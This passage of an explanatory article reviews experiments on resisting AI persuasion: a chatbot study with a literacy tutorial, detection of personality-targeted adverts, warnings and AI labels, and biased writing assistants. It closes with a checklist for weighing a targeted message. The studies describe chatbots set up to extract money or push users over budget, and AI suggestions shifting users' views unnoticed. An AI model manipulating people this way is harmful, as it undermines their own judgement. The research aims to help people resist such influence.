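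Everyone then talked to a chatbot in one of three scenarios, assigned at random. One chatbot asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, without offering a cause. The third helped people book hotels while steering them towards "featured" ones. No real money changed hands.

| Scenario | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
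| Charity donation | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
| Money without a cause | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
| Featured hotel | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| All scenarios | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

After adjustment for factors such as education and experience with AI, people who took the tutorial had 42% lower odds of giving in to the chatbot (p = .045). The share who gave in fell by 11 percentage points, or about a fifth, not by 42%. The result is fragile. The 95% range runs from 66% lower odds to only 1% lower, and the difference was not statistically significant in any single scenario. Another analysis of the same data gave a p-value of .053, just above the usual limit of .05.

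That other analysis was a mediation analysis, which tests whether an effect works through an intermediate step. The researchers tested two possible steps, greater AI literacy and lower trust in AI, and found no evidence for either. People who took the tutorial rated their AI literacy higher (55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4), but higher self-ratings did not predict resistance to the chatbot. Trust in AI was about the same in both groups. Actual knowledge might still have helped, but the study measured it with only two questions.

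The tutorial may also have worked because it taught people about persuasion. Four of its nine tasks covered manipulation or persuasion, including how a model tailors a message to an individual. A lesson on sales tactics that never mentioned AI might have worked as well.

General wariness is another possible explanation, because the tutorial reduced donations to the charity about as much as payments to the chatbot that offered no cause. The gap between the two acceptance rates, a rough measure of how well people told the two requests apart, was 43.5 percentage points after the video and 43.0 after the tutorial.

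Fan and colleagues acknowledge this problem but see some signs of better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more on average to the charity ($72 versus $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43 versus $61), but only 11 people in each group paid the other chatbot. People who had taken the tutorial also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, which the researchers find encouraging because they consider that scenario ethical. Yet they had instructed the chatbot to promote a particular hotel and encourage people to go over budget for it, so a higher rating may not reflect better judgement.

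The study provides even less evidence about personality targeting, because the chatbots received people's demographic details, not their personality traits, and no group talked to a chatbot that lacked those details. Hackenburg and Margetts found that this kind of personalisation did not make AI messages more persuasive, so there may have been no targeting effect for the tutorial to reduce.

### Learning to spot a targeted advert

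Thinking about one's own personality can make it easier to recognise adverts aimed at it. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) showed 284 women in the UK ten beauty adverts, half designed for extraverts and half for introverts. The slogans included "Love the spotlight" for extraverts and "Beauty isn't always about being on show" for introverts. The women had to say which adverts were aimed at their own personality type.

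Beforehand, about half the women answered eight questions about how extraverted they were and saw how they compared with other people. They then classified 90% of the adverts correctly. The others, who answered questions about their attitude to technology, classified 64% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A second experiment, with 544 women, tested which part of the exercise helped. Nobody saw their results before judging the adverts.

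| What the women did first | Adverts classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Read about extraversion and answered questions about their own | 83% |
| Only read about extraversion | 72% |
| Read about attitudes to technology and answered questions about their own | 67% |
| Only read about attitudes to technology | 70% |

Knowing which trait the advertisers were using made little difference unless the women also considered where they themselves stood on that trait. The benefit remained when the researchers accounted for a general tendency to say yes, so the exercise improved the women's ability to tell targeted ads from others.

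However, the task was easier than spotting a targeted message at work. The women knew that every advert was aimed at some personality type, and those who had just read "You are extraverted" needed only to pick the extraverted slogans. Targeted messages may also be much rarer in practice. Suppose 5% of the messages a manager receives are written to fit their personality, and the manager classifies 90% of each kind correctly. Among 1,000 messages, the manager would spot 45 of the 50 targeted ones but also suspect 95 of the others, so only about a third of the 140 suspected messages would be targeted.

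The researchers also did not measure whether spotting an advert made it less persuasive. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* raises the practical problem that the exercise requires people to fill in a personality questionnaire, and proposes using software to detect targeted messages instead.

### Warnings and labels

Carrella and colleagues used software of this kind to test whether a warning would help. They ran three studies with a total of 1,767 people, in which each participant rated 15 political ads. Ten of the ads suited the participant's level of openness, and five of those ten came with a pop-up warning. In the second and third studies, the warning began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you."

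| Average persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | Not targeted | Targeted | Targeted, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Second study | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| Third study | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The warning had a statistically significant effect only in the third study, and the researchers considered even that effect too small to matter. But they treated any effect below about 0.13 points as negligible, and that threshold is more than half the advantage of targeting in each study, so the warning could still have had a small but useful effect. The researchers suggest that some people may have taken the warning as confirmation that the ad suited them.

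Telling people exactly how a message was made may not help either. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had 471 people compare iPhone ads written for different personalities. One group learned that an AI had written the ads, another also learned that it had tailored them to personality, and a third learned neither. Neither disclosure detectably changed people's preference for ads that suited their own traits.

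A label that only identifies a message as AI-written gives readers less information to judge it by. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label naming an expert AI as the author, some saw one naming a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the groups, although about 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The messages were not personalised, and the researchers had corrected any factual errors, so readers had no strong reason to resist them. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less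 persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a human as the author.

Warnings about bias also failed in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants wrote about social issues while an AI suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most did not notice the bias or its influence. Warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. The suggestions shifted attitudes less when they were shown as fixed text instead of as sentence completions, so part of the effect seems to come from people working the AI's views into their own writing.

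Warnings were more successful in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, in which people classified cases with help from a biased AI. Telling people how often the AI was wrong made them less likely to follow its biased recommendations in one experiment, and a general warning had the same effect in another. In a third experiment, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong advice, but it made them less likely to repeat the AI's errors when they later worked alone. Warnings may help more with this kind of task because people can check the advice against the case itself, while a political ad often gives readers nothing to check it against.

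### Training in base rates or bias

None of these experiments trained people to use base rates or resist confirmation bias and then showed them targeted messages. A direct test would need four groups, with trained and untrained people each seeing either a targeted or a general message.

Suppose the general message changed untrained people's opinions by 8 points and the targeted one by 10. If the same messages changed trained people's opinions by 5 and 7 points, training would have made them harder to persuade without reducing the advantage of targeting. If both messages changed their opinions by 5 points, training would have removed that advantage. Some of the messages should also make well-supported claims, to show whether training helps people tell these from poorly supported ones.

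### A procedure for a suspected targeted message

A recommendation can be right even if someone wrote it to fit the reader, so the reader doesn't need to prove that it was targeted. The aim is to judge it as if it had been written in plain words. The first step below draws on the experiments by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues. The other steps adapt checks for ordinary AI outputs, and their usefulness against targeted messages is an inference.

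1. Name the trait or worry that the message appeals to, and consider how strongly it applies to you. The head writes, "I worry about letting pupils down."
2. Rewrite the message as plain claims, without the story, the compliments or anything about you. The head is left with "This programme raises reading scores."
3. Replace the story with a count. The head asks how many schools bought the programme and how many saw scores rise, and learns that it was 6 out of 40. If the company won't say, the claim remains unsupported.
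4. Ask what the result measured. A rise on the company's own quiz might not mean that pupils read better.
5. Show the plain claims to a colleague who has not seen the original message, and get their opinion before giving yours.
6. Look for contrary evidence from a source the sender did not choose. The head could call some of the 34 schools where scores did not rise and ask why.
7. Apply the same acceptance threshold as for any other recommendation. If the head finds no reason to expect better than the 15% success rate, buying the programme makes sense only if missing a real improvement would be nearly six times as costly as wasting the money.
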